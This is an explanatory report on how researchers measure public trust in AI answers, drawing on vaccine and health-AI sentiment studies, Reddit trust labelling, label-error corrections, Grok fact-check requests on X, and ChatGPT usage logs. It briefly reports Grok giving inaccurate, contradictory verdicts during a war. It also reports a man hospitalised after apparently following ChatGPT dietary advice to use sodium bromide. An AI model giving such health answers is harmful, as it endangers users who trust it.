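In Australia, vaccinations were slightly higher on days when tweets about COVID-19 vaccines were more negative. Yousef, Dietrich and Rundle-Thiele (2022), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, classified 137,523 Australian tweets about the vaccines from February to October 2021 and found that 66% were negative. The correlation between negative sentiment and daily vaccinations was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the daily variation. Australians were angry about the slow rollout and the shortage of doses, a complaint one would expect from people who want a vaccine.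 By March 2022, 95% of people over 16 had received at least one dose, so it would have been a serious mistake to read the negative tweets as reluctance.

### Replacing human annotators

Labelling thousands of posts by hand for every new subject is slow. In a later project with the same lead author, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A suite of large language models for public health infoveillance*, trained six language models to label posts from a written instruction, without labelled examples of the task. They tested the models on 19 English tasks and 20 in other languages, mostly using F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of posts given a label that deserve it, with recall, the share of deserving posts that receive it:

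F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The largest model averaged 57.9% on the English tasks, compared with 50.7% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It scored 91.2% at distinguishing personal stories from news, but only 28.8% at detecting distrust of policymakers, where no model in the comparison reached 30%. The earlier vaccine classifier, trained on the hand-labelled posts, had scored 79% on a similar category, distrust of government. The two tests used different data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that distrust is hard to recognize from an instruction alone.

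### Health AI on X in 2023

Wass and colleagues adapted the vaccine method to opinions about health AI. They collected 786,750 English posts published on X between January 1 and December 5, 2023, that contained the word "health" and an AI term such as "ChatGPT" or "natural language processing". Removing duplicates left 394,533 posts, and exclusions under OpenAI's rules on violent and adult content reduced the labeled set to 388,009.

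Removing duplicates means that a statement 5,000 people reposted unchanged counts only once. The percentages are therefore shares of distinct statements and don't show what users of X saw most often.

The team chose six attributes from earlier research on attitudes to AI: usefulness, safety, privacy, ethics, quality and trustworthiness. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, classified each post as agreeing that AI had a given attribute, disagreeing, or irrelevant. It also labelled each post's overall sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. The team had planned to include importance and accessibility, but dropped them because too few posts called health AI unimportant or inaccessible.

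The researchers tried four kinds of prompt: the instruction alone, the instruction with three labelled examples, and a version of each that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The version with both examples and reasoning included a written explanation for each example, and it often worked best.

The researchers tested the prompts on posts from outside the study period. They hand-labelled 150 posts for each attribute and 150 for sentiment, with 50 per class in each set. They accepted a prompt if its weighted F1, an average over the three classes, exceeded 0.6. GPT-4 did better on every attribute, but they used GPT-3.5-Turbo for the full collection because it cost less.

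| | F1, GPT-3.5-Turbo | F1, GPT-4 | Favorable posts in the full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sentiment | 0.71 | 0.74 | 65.26% |
| Usefulness | 0.69 | 0.77 | 92.37% |
| Privacy | 0.66 | 0.76 | 66.69% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.61 | 0.63 | 81.35% |

The percentages in the last three rows exclude posts labelled irrelevant. GPT-3.5-Turbo classified 168,041 posts, about 43% of the collection, as taking a position on trust, and labelled 81.35% of those as trusting. People were most divided on privacy, and 33.31% of the posts on that subject expressed worry. Only 9.45% of all posts were negative about health AI.

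These findings all describe English-language posts from ChatGPT's first full year. People have since had three more years to use chatbots and be disappointed by them, so the figures are at best a baseline.

### Posts on Reddit up to 2025

Later studies of Reddit found much less enthusiasm. *Public perceptions of AI in healthcare* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 36,555 posts and comments about medical AI from 35 forums, written between March 2020 and March 2025. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied opinions of chatbots used for any purpose. It used 668,063 posts from 20 forums between October 2022 and December 2025, and measured sentiment in the posts that named a single AI product or company.

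| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health AI on X, 2023 | 65% | 25% | 9% |
| Health AI on Reddit, 2020–2025 | 41% | 24% | 35% |
| Chatbots on Reddit, 2022–2025 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

The first two rows concern the same subject, but the negative share is almost four times as high on Reddit. The two studies used different platforms, periods, keywords and labelling models, and a reader can't separate the effects of these differences from the studies alone. A health agency that had commissioned only one of them would have formed a confident and possibly wrong impression of public opinion.

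Changes within one source are easier to interpret. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. The share for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025. They also compared posts before and after each new model's release and read samples to learn what people were writing about.

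Few of the largest swings had much to do with whether people believed the answers. The negative share rose most, by 16 percentage points, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Posts about DeepSeek went from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it, and many of the new ones complained of errors, downtime and failed attempts to get access. Like the Australians waiting for vaccines, these people were angry because they could not get something they wanted. The negative share rose by 10 points when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Some people complained of worse performance and disrupted work, while others mourned GPT-4o as a lost companion. The largest improvement came with the release of Claude 4, which made a coding tool widely available.

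*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) measures trust instead of general sentiment. The researchers collected 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit forums, dated November 2022 to June 2025. GPT-5.1 labelled 31% of them as expressing trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither. The researchers concluded that trust modestly outweighs distrust.

The team's human annotators, in contrast, found more distrust than trust. Of the 2,227 hand-labelled posts that the team kept, 44% expressed distrust and 36% trust. GPT-5.1's known errors don't explain the difference, because on the test posts it gave the trust label too rarely and the distrust label slightly too often. The hand-labelled posts may have differed from the rest, although the team describes the sample as representative. The safest conclusion is that trust and distrust were both common on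 these forums, but it is uncertain which was more common.

### What a "trust" label includes

Pessianzadeh and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to rely on a system despite uncertainty, but their annotators applied the label more broadly. In one post labelled as trust, a person said they enjoyed having ChatGPT explain technical subjects as if to a medieval noble. In a post labelled as distrust, another person complained that GPT-4 had become slow and kept returning errors. These posts express satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and either writer might accept or reject the next medical answer they received.

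The five annotators who labelled each post also disagreed a good deal. Their kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team discarded the 17% of posts on which no three annotators agreed or that failed other quality checks, so GPT-5.1's overall F1 of 0.80 comes from posts that people found easier to label. The model scored 0.84 on clear trust and 0.89 on clear distrust, but only 0.24 on posts that expressed both. It found 15% of those, so the 1% figure for mixed posts is probably too low. This matters for AI answers because a person can sensibly trust a chatbot for recipes and distrust it for drug doses, and the model tends to miss posts that express both views.

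A post's tone can also mislead tools that classify its stance. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding* (Hutchinson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools, including ChatGPT-4, on 400 Australian tweets about pandemic measures such as masks and vaccines. Two human coders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.75, but no tool reached 0.5 against the human labels. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the human coder on 55% of the tweets coded as positive and 38% of those coded as neutral. The human coders' rule was to count attacks on opponents of vaccination as support for vaccines, however hostile they sounded. Posts about AI need a similar rule. For example, "Three doctors missed it and ChatGPT got it in a minute" is angry but expresses trust in the chatbot. Newer models probably handle such cases better than the 2024 version tested here, but researchers still have to check.

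Marketing can also be mistaken for public enthusiasm. Wass and colleagues sorted a cleaned set of 268,347 posts into ten topics. The largest, with 16% of posts, was the tech industry, which included direct marketing by companies. Another 12% concerned research, including many announcements of conferences and jobs. A second language model detected optimism in 98% of the industry posts and 97% of the research posts. One of the examples for another topic, on algorithms and data, is a company's praise of its own product.

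In a rough check using the published counts, leaving out both topics lowers the share of optimistic posts from 84% to 78%. Marketing in those two topics therefore does not account for most of the optimism, though this check can't detect promotion in the other eight, and marketing could have a larger effect on the trust figure. Marketing may also matter more when comparing regions. The Eastern Mediterranean had the most favorable posts on all six attributes and the highest share of posts about the tech industry, at 27%, so the public's apparent confidence there may partly reflect company marketing.

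*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) applied a stricter filter to 595,403 posts from January 2023 to September 2024 on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. The researchers kept only posts that discussed AI's consequences for society, about a quarter of the total, and excluded marketing, product announcements, tutorials and financial information. They studied topics and stances in the remaining posts, and measured trust separately with a survey.

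### Correcting for wrong labels

Suppose every post about trust is either trusting or distrustful, and a model labels some of them wrongly. Its sensitivity is the share of trusting posts that it labels as trusting. Its specificity is the share of distrustful posts that it labels as distrustful. If the true share of trusting posts is *p*, the observed share is

observed = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

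The first term counts the trusting posts that the model labelled correctly, and the second the distrustful posts that it mistook for trusting ones. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction when an imperfect test overstates or understates how common a disease is. The published F1 scores for health AI do not determine sensitivity or specificity, so the values below are assumptions. The observed share is 81.35% in every row.

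| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected share of trusting posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 94% |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 70% |

In the last row, the model labels half of the distrustful posts as trusting, and the share of distrustful posts rises from 19% to 30%. In the first row, that share falls to 6%. Wass and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 81.16% to 81.53% for the trust figure. That interval covers only chance variation from sampling, which is tiny with 168,041 posts. Labelling errors could easily move the result by ten points or more.

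A benchmark with 50 posts per class is too small to pin down the corrected share of trusting posts. If the model labelled 45 of 50 trusting posts correctly, its measured sensitivity would be 0.90, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.98. With specificity held at 0.60, the corrected share would be 98% at the lowest sensitivity and 71% at the highest. Uncertainty about specificity would widen the range further.

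Because the benchmark has equal numbers of trusting and distrustful posts, it also overstates how reliable a "distrustful" label would be on real posts. In the middle row of the table, sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.60. On a test with 50 trusting and 50 distrustful posts, the model labels 35 as distrustful, and 30 of those labels (86%) are correct. Among 1,000 real posts, of which 827 are trusting and 173 distrustful, it labels about 187 as distrustful, and only 104 of those labels (56%) are correct. The share falls because trusting posts are so much more common that even a 10% error rate produces many false reports of distrust. An analyst reading the "distrustful" posts to learn what worried people would find no distrust in nearly half of them.

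Posts with no position on trust add further error, since a model can misclassify them as expressing trust or distrust. A full correction needs the error rates for all three classes. The Reddit study of trust has a similar weakness, because posts expressing neither trust nor distrust made up 17% of its hand-labelled sample but 41% of the labels in the full collection.

Labelling errors distort estimates of trends less than estimates of levels. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the observed share changes by the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, that factor is 0.5, so a real ten-point fall in trust would appear as a five-point fall. But error rates may change when a new product brings new slang and jokes.

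The best remedy, which would cost little, is to have people label 1,200 posts drawn at random from the collection. If about 43% took a position on trust, as GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels imply, a team would have about 520 relevant posts and could estimate the trusting share to within about 3.5 percentage points without using a model. The team could also use the same posts to measure the model's errors in real conditions, then apply the corrected model to weeks or regions with too few hand-labelled posts. Getting people to agree on what counts as trust would still be difficult.

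### Opinions about AI and reactions to its answers

Even perfect labels would mostly describe opinions about AI in general. Among the product mentions that Rahimzadeh and colleagues extracted from Reddit, 41.5% identified only the company, and 7.6% identified the exact version of a model. A researcher who doesn't know which model a person used, let alone what it told them, cannot tell whether that person's trust was misplaced. View counts measure exposure to somebody's opinion of AI rather than to an AI answer.

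People's general opinions of AI are also a poor guide to how they will treat a particular answer. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* draws on interviews with 68 students and teachers at a high school. One participant trusted AI for practical work but not for news. Another used AI drafts for unimportant tasks and checked specialized answers against academic sources. If either of them praised or criticized "AI" in a post, readers would learn little about what that person would do with its advice on a medicine.

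Some posts show how a person reacted to a particular AI answer. The writer may include a screenshot, or the exchange may be public, as when people ask the chatbot Grok questions on X. These posts can reveal misplaced trust that search data would often miss, because people who believe a wrong answer have little reason to search further. For example, someone may publicly thank a chatbot for dosing advice without knowing that it is dangerously wrong, and a pharmacist who reads the post can recognize the error. A health agency could collect such cases to learn which wrong answers are circulating and what makes them convincing. It could not use them to calculate a rate of over-trust, because nobody knows how many people received the same answer and did not post about it.

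Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI post images or other media and guess whether AI made them. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) compared the guesses with verified answers over a period that ran into early 2026. The community's average suspicion that an item was AI-made was 74% for AI items and 37% for real ones, so its members could tell them apart to some degree. But suspicion of both kinds rose over time. The odds that the community would mistake a real item for AI grew by about 16% a month. Its accuracy on AI items improved at a similar rate, though that change fell just short of statistical significance.

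People on this forum are looking for fakes, and they judge media rather than answers to their own questions, so the numbers don't apply to patients reading a chatbot's advice. But because the researchers had verified answers about which items were genuine, they could see that members were increasingly rejecting genuine ones. Without those answers, they would have seen only that members were growing warier.

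## Public requests to a chatbot on X

People who post opinions about AI seldom include the answer that prompted them, but on X the answer is often in the same thread. Anyone can tag Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, under another person's post and ask "is this true?" Grok usually replies within minutes, and people who never asked for the answer can see it, like it, share it or argue with it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that private chatbot conversations leave no such record outside the company that runs the chatbot.

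When a reader asks Grok about a post claiming that a vaccine ingredient is toxic, a researcher can check the claim, read the exact answer, and see whether the reader thanks Grok, disputes the answer or doesn't reply. These public exchanges come closer than any search index to the record needed to detect misplaced trust. But so far, researchers have studied the requests and answers much more than the reactions.

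### Who asks

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected English-language fact-check requests that X users addressed to Grok or to a bot from the AI search company Perplexity. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, give the latest count as 1,555,275 requests between February and September 2025, citing a September 2026 revision of the study. In the February 2026 version, these requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. A rise in requests to Grok may therefore reflect which party's supporters are active that week. X users also differ from the general public in other ways.

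Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied requests of every kind in *Asking Grok*. They matched a random sample of Grok's replies from March 7 to May 28, 2025, the first months after Grok joined X, with the requests that prompted them, which gave 169,137 exchanges. A language model sorted the requests by purpose. General questions made up 36.6%, requests to verify a claim 17.8%, debate 12.5% and humor 9.9%. As a check, two research assistants labelled 500 exchanges, and their agreement with each other on purpose had a kappa of 0.67.

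Language may explain much of the gap between 17.8% and 7.6%. Renault and colleagues counted only requests in English, which made up 48.9% of the later sample. If English speakers ask for verification as often as others do, English verification requests would make up about 8.7% of that sample.

In the same sample, 76.8% of users had made only one request, and Bobek and colleagues conclude that adoption was wide but shallow. This probably overstates how shallow it was, because they sampled replies rather than users. If they collected one exchange in fifty, someone who had asked Grok ten times would have an 18% chance of appearing in the data, and would then usually appear only once. The figure therefore doesn't show that most people tried Grok and gave up on it. Repeated use would be weak evidence that people found the earlier answers worth having, but measuring it requires collecting every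 request made by a sample of users.

### How many people see an answer

The median Grok reply in the sample had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so fewer than 44 people may have seen the reply.

Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes in the 182,707 threads that Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected from March to October 2025 for *@GrokSet*. This sample differs from the one with a median of zero, but the two figures are what one would expect if a few replies in very popular threads attract most of the attention. In an invented example where 99 replies have 44 impressions each and one has 100,000, that one reply accounts for 96% of all impressions. A health agency that wants to measure exposure should therefore add up impressions instead of counting replies, and check the most-viewed answers first.

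Migliarini and colleagues also compared Grok's replies with people's replies in the same thread, to control for the thread's popularity. Grok's replies drew about 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. The researchers suggest that people use Grok as a tool but don't treat it as a fellow participant. That may be right, but people might also leave an answer alone because it settled the question or because they see no point in arguing with a bot, so engagement is poor evidence of trust.

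### The posts that people question

Wack and Warren studied what people doubt by taking a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and included "is this true", "is this correct" or "fact-check this". The sample contained 47,899 queries, which implies about 8,000 a day on X as a whole. They excluded queries about posts that had since disappeared or were themselves replies, which left 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts.

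A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then sorted Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Two people independently coded 100 of the answers. They often disagreed with the model about which answers were mixed, but when a person and the model both chose true or false, they agreed at least 95% of the time.

Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Counting each query separately lowers the share to 46.9%, because the posts it judged false attracted more queries. Both figures exclude mixed and declined answers. Among all posts with an answer, Grok judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false.

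Wack and Warren conclude that people question accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. If so, many of these people were too suspicious, though of other people's posts rather than of AI. The finding also matters for using requests to detect misinformation. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, introduced a public dashboard of the posts that draw the most fact-checking requests, reasoning that a high number of requests is a good sign of possible viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. The second possibility is important, because even in the most-liked fifth of the posts that Wack and Warren studied, Grok judged 49.1% true.

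Requests to Grok are still a useful indicator of which claims people want checked. In the two-month sample, a health agency would have found 723 posts about health and medicine that at least one reader had questioned, and it could have answered the most-viewed ones itself.

### Checking Grok's verdicts

To check Grok's verdicts, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate posts as true, false or uncertain. The revised version of their paper covers 188 posts. On these, Grok-3, the 2025 model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

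Grok thus matched a fact-checker about as well as another fact-checker did, but the professionals disagreed about four posts in ten, so a single professional's rating can't serve as ground truth. Researchers could analyze only the posts on which all three agree, but those are probably the easy ones, and people may be most easily misled by answers on the hard ones. The 188 posts were also not a random sample of what people ask about, because each had an answer from both Grok and Perplexity.

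Researchers also need to check the answers people received on X. In the February version of the study, models accessed through Grok's developer interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. A team that tested only the developer version could conclude that a person had rejected a good answer when the bot had given a bad one.

Wack and Warren used Perplexity's search-based model to check Grok's verdicts on 600 queries. Among the posts it could classify, its verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. They used these rates to correct the share of queries that Grok answered with "true", much as one corrects for a classifier's errors. The correction raised the share from 46.9% to 50.2%, with a 95% interval of 46.3% to 54.3%. The share changes little because the two kinds of disagreement nearly cancel out, but the models disagreed on about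 one in six of Grok's "true" verdicts and one in five of its "false" ones, which matters a great deal for judging any single exchange. Two models can also make the same mistake, in which case their agreement overstates accuracy.

Grok's verdicts can be compared with human ones from Community Notes, X's own fact-checking program. Volunteers write short notes on posts, and X displays a note beneath the post if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's final sample had a displayed note. The notes tended to match Grok's verdicts, appearing on 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated false and 1.6% of those it rated true.

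X displays notes only when they flag a post as misleading, so it displayed none of the 2,981 notes in which volunteers confirmed posts in the sample. Displayed notes can therefore reveal when Grok calls a false post true, but not when it calls a true post false. Of the posts with displayed notes, Grok judged 152 true. In 57% of the 171 notes on these posts, volunteers called the central claim false, so either they or Grok had made a mistake. In most of the others, they objected to the framing, missing context or a detail, which would not make Grok's verdict wrong.

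The notes also arrive too late to help most people who ask. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first query about the post. Grok may also be making notes scarcer. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from earlier trends. Other changes on X could have contributed. Bobek and colleagues compared individual posts and found no clear link between the number of Grok requests and the chance of a helpful note. If Zhou and Hou are right that Grok caused the decline, researchers will lose some of their outside check on Grok as more people use it.

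### Doubt about the post and trust in the answer

People who ask Grok about a post have a question, or want to appear to have one, and think it worth asking a chatbot. They may not believe the reply. Neither Bobek and colleagues nor Wack and Warren measured whether people accepted Grok's answers.

Migliarini and colleagues go further and describe Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in political arguments. In one of their examples, a user asks which of three Nigerian politicians a voter should choose on competence and credibility. Such requests fit the description, but a person in an argument may ask Grok because they expect their opponent to accept its answer, or because they expect the answer to support their own side, in which case they might ignore one that didn't.

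People who believe Grok's answers often have no cited source to check. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no support.

The best evidence on belief comes from an experiment that Renault and colleagues ran alongside their count. They showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity and measured how accurate their beliefs were. The fact-checks changed beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when told it came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity.

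The experiment shows that Grok's answers can persuade people who read them, and that readers respond partly to the name. The name is always visible on X, so a hostile reaction to one of Grok's answers may be a reaction to Grok or its owner, and the same words from another bot might have drawn no objection. One important difference between the participants and people on X is that the participants had not chosen to ask.

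### Jokes and mockery

Some people who ask "is this true?" already know the claim is false. Estimates of how common this is range from about 5% to 24.4%, but each measures something different.

| Study | What counts as insincere | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | Bot answers to fact-checking requests that the researchers excluded as humorous | About 5% |
| Bobek and colleagues | Requests of any kind whose main purpose is humor | 9.9% |
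| Wack and Warren | Fact-checking queries that are rhetorical or contain no real question | 24.4% |

The lowest figure will miss jokes that the bot answered seriously. The middle figure includes requests such as "roast me", which are clearly not fact-checks. A mocking "is this true?" may have been labeled as verification, because each request received only one label.

The highest figure seems to depend partly on missing posts. Wack and Warren report that 24.4% of all 47,899 queries were not counted as sincere. In their final sample, 31,696 of the 36,675 queries counted as sincere, which leaves 13.6%. The share among the excluded queries must therefore be about 60%. Many of those queries were about posts that had disappeared. The model was supposed to judge each query against the post it replied to, and to put unclassifiable queries in the same residual category as those that asked nothing.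 It may have used that category when there was no post to read. For queries about posts that are still online, 13.6% is probably the better estimate.

Excluding the insincere queries raised the share of posts judged true only slightly, from 51.4% to 53.2%, so they have little effect on that result. They could distort a measure of trust more. Someone who tags Grok under an absurd post to embarrass its writer already thinks the post is wrong, but expects Grok to answer correctly in public. Researchers should exclude such requests when measuring doubt about posts, but might want to keep them when studying trust in Grok.

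Tone is also hard to interpret. *‘Grok, is this true?’ (2026)* examined 525 replies that mentioned Grok under posts by Portuguese parties and their leaders before the May 2025 election. Most mentions had a negative framing, and only 1% had a positive tone. People who tag a chatbot under a politician's post are often attacking the politician, so the negativity may not reflect distrust of Grok.

### Missing posts and limits on asking

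By August 2026, when Wack and Warren retrieved the posts that people had questioned that winter, 11.5% had been deleted, hidden or removed. People may be more likely to delete a post after others show it to be false. If Grok had judged only 30% of the missing posts true, the overall share judged true would fall from 51% to about 49%.

Deletion is a bigger problem for studying reactions. Someone who trusted a wrong answer and repeated it in a reply has a reason to delete that reply after learning better, but someone who rightly objected does not. Threads collected months later would therefore make people look more discerning than they were. Migliarini and colleagues recovered every message in about 89.7% of their threads, within the limits they set, and they share only the posts' identification numbers, so other researchers will find more gaps when they download the text. A monitoring project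 would have to save reactions as they appear and decide in advance how to handle deleted posts.

X also controls who gets an answer. Wack and Warren note that X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers at times of high demand, though it did not do so during the two months they studied. Monitoring that spanned the periods before and after this change might show a drop in requests, or a change in who was asking, unrelated to public opinion.

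The limit is most likely to apply when news breaks and many people ask at once, which is also when Grok has made serious mistakes. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory verdicts. During a similar crisis today, the record might include only subscribers' reactions to answers that nonsubscribers could read but not request.

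### Reactions that could reveal trust

People's reactions to an answer from Grok sometimes suggest whether they believed it, but each of these reactions has at least one other plausible explanation.

| Reaction | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the answer as proof in an argument | Trust | The answer happens to suit the person's side |
| Sharing or quoting the answer | Trust | Mockery of the answer |
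| Correcting or deleting the original post | Reliance | Pressure from other users |
| Disputing the answer with a source | Distrust | Testing whether Grok will change its mind |
| Asking a second bot | Distrust | A habit of checking everything twice |

Follow-up questions can be especially hard to classify. In one thread from the @GrokSet collection, a user asks about the side effects of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative, and Grok cites the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The user later asks Grok whether the CDC is a reliable source. The second question looks like distrust of the CDC, and perhaps of the earlier answer, yet the user trusts Grok enough to ask it to assess its own source.

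*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) coded reactions to corrections for hostility rather than belief. It compared 50 replies in which people corrected a false claim in their own words with 50 in which they invoked Grok. The claims concerned elections, vaccines, immigration, climate change and mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 direct corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the person who made them, compared with none of the Grok corrections.

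Caramancion suggests that attributing the judgment to an AI system makes the disagreement less personal, but the study's design allows more mundane explanations. The Grok group included replies that only asked whether a claim was true, and a question gives less offense than a contradiction. The study also included only corrections that had at least one reply. Grok's own answer could apparently meet that requirement, so some of the Grok corrections may have had no human reaction. The coding covered only attacks on the person, so a reply that called Grok a liar would not have counted. The finding of zero attacks therefore does not show how many of the 50 answers readers believed.

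None of these studies coded whether the person who asked then accepted or rejected the answer. This would be hard to add to the study by Migliarini and colleagues, who started from a reply by Grok and worked back up the thread. Their method would tend to miss whatever people wrote below Grok's last reply, including a simple "thanks" or "that's wrong". A study of trust would need to start from the answer and collect everything beneath it.

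### What a count of reactions could measure

Even a complete collection would leave out people who read an answer and said nothing. Bobek and colleagues found a median of zero replies, which suggests that nearly all readers are in this group. Those who do write probably include a disproportionate share of doubters, since people have more reason to write when they disagree.

Suppose Grok answers 10,000 requests, 8,000 of them correctly. The people who asked accept 90% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Of those who accept an answer, 2% say so publicly, compared with 20% of those who reject one.

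| | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted publicly | Rejected publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (8,000) | 7,200 | 800 | 144 | 160 |
| Wrong answers (2,000) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |

A researcher who sees only the public reactions would estimate over-trust at 9% (20 out of 220) and under-trust at 53% (160 out of 304). The true rates are 50% and 10%. The researcher would report that the population is far too suspicious of AI, when its main problem is that it believes half of the wrong answers.

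One measure, the odds ratio, is the same in the public reactions as in all reactions. The odds of acceptance are the number of people who accept an answer divided by the number who reject it. The true odds are 9 for right answers (7,200 to 800) and 1 for wrong answers, so the odds ratio is 9. In the public reactions the odds are 0.9 and 0.1, so the ratio is again 9. Epidemiologists rely on the same property in case-control studies, where they recruit sick people at a much higher rate than healthy ones. An odds ratio of 1 means that people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, as in Town B in the earlier example, while the ratio in Town A is 51.

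Public reactions could therefore show how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even though they can't show how many wrong answers people believe. This works only if people's willingness to post depends on whether they accept the answer, and not on whether it is right. That may well not hold, because a person who rejects a wrong answer can often link to evidence, which makes posting more rewarding. If 40% of people who reject wrong answers posted instead of 20%, the observed ratio would be 18, and the public would look twice as discerning as it is. Researchers could test for this by sending a short questionnaire to a random sample of people who asked Grok something and didn't post a reaction to its answer.

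## Usage logs, browsing panels and audits of AI answers

AI companies' own logs are the fullest record of the answers people get in private, but the companies publish only summaries. Outside researchers can get some of the missing information by tracking volunteers' browsing and by sending test questions to AI systems to see how often the answers are wrong.

### What company logs contain

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, analyzed a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. They estimated that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. According to Empirical Economics of AI, a website that summarizes research, ChatGPT then had 700 million weekly users, who sent 2.6 billion messages a day.

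The researchers removed personal information from about 1.1 million messages and had language models categorize them, so that no researcher had to read them, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The models also saw up to ten earlier messages from the conversation, since a message such as "and for a child?" is unclear by itself. To study users' jobs and education, the team used a clean room, a secure system in which analysts can match two sets of records but see only totals. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that the minimum group size was 100 users and that 49% of messages asked for information or advice. At the July 2025 rate, that is about 1.3 billion messages a day.

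In January 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health and that the subject accounted for more than 5% of all messages, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* adds that one in four of more than 800 million regular users asked about health each week. These figures are consistent if the average person who asked about health did so on 1.4 days a week. But Fierce Healthcare also puts health traffic at "billions of messages each week", and 5% of 2.6 billion messages a day is only 0.9 billion a week. Total traffic would have had to more than double in six months to make up the difference.

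Another of OpenAI's figures is weak evidence that people turn to ChatGPT when they can't reach a doctor. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. A clinic that opens from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 76% of the week, and for 64% of the hours between seven in the morning and eleven at night, so people who asked at random times of the day would produce much the same figure.

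Labeling errors can distort these shares, as they do for posts, especially when a category is rare. If a model recognized 90% of health messages and mislabeled 2% of other messages as health messages, a reported share of 5% would correspond to a true share of 3.4%.

### What outsiders can check

Because OpenAI's researchers published their categories and instructions, others can apply them to other conversations. A second *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, applied them to conversations donated by users and found the categories coarse. "Seeking Information", for example, covers everything from interpreting symptoms to celebrity trivia, so a health agency can learn very little from how many conversations fall into it.

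Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers on *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of more than a million conversations from people who used a free chatbot and agreed to share what they wrote. Anyone can check a classifier's labels against these messages. But people who know that strangers may read their messages probably leave out embarrassing symptoms, so a classifier that works on WildChat may do worse on private conversations.

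The published summaries also describe what people ask but not whether the answers were right. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. OpenAI's statistics would count his question only as a health message. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation and never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

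### How many searches show an AI answer

Researchers can study Google's AI Overviews without the company's help. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults let an app record their browsing in March 2025. The app captured the addresses of the pages they visited but not the contents, so the researchers repeated all 68,879 searches in April and noted which ones produced an AI Overview. By this measure, 58% of participants made at least one search that produced an overview. Some may have seen a different overview in March, or none.

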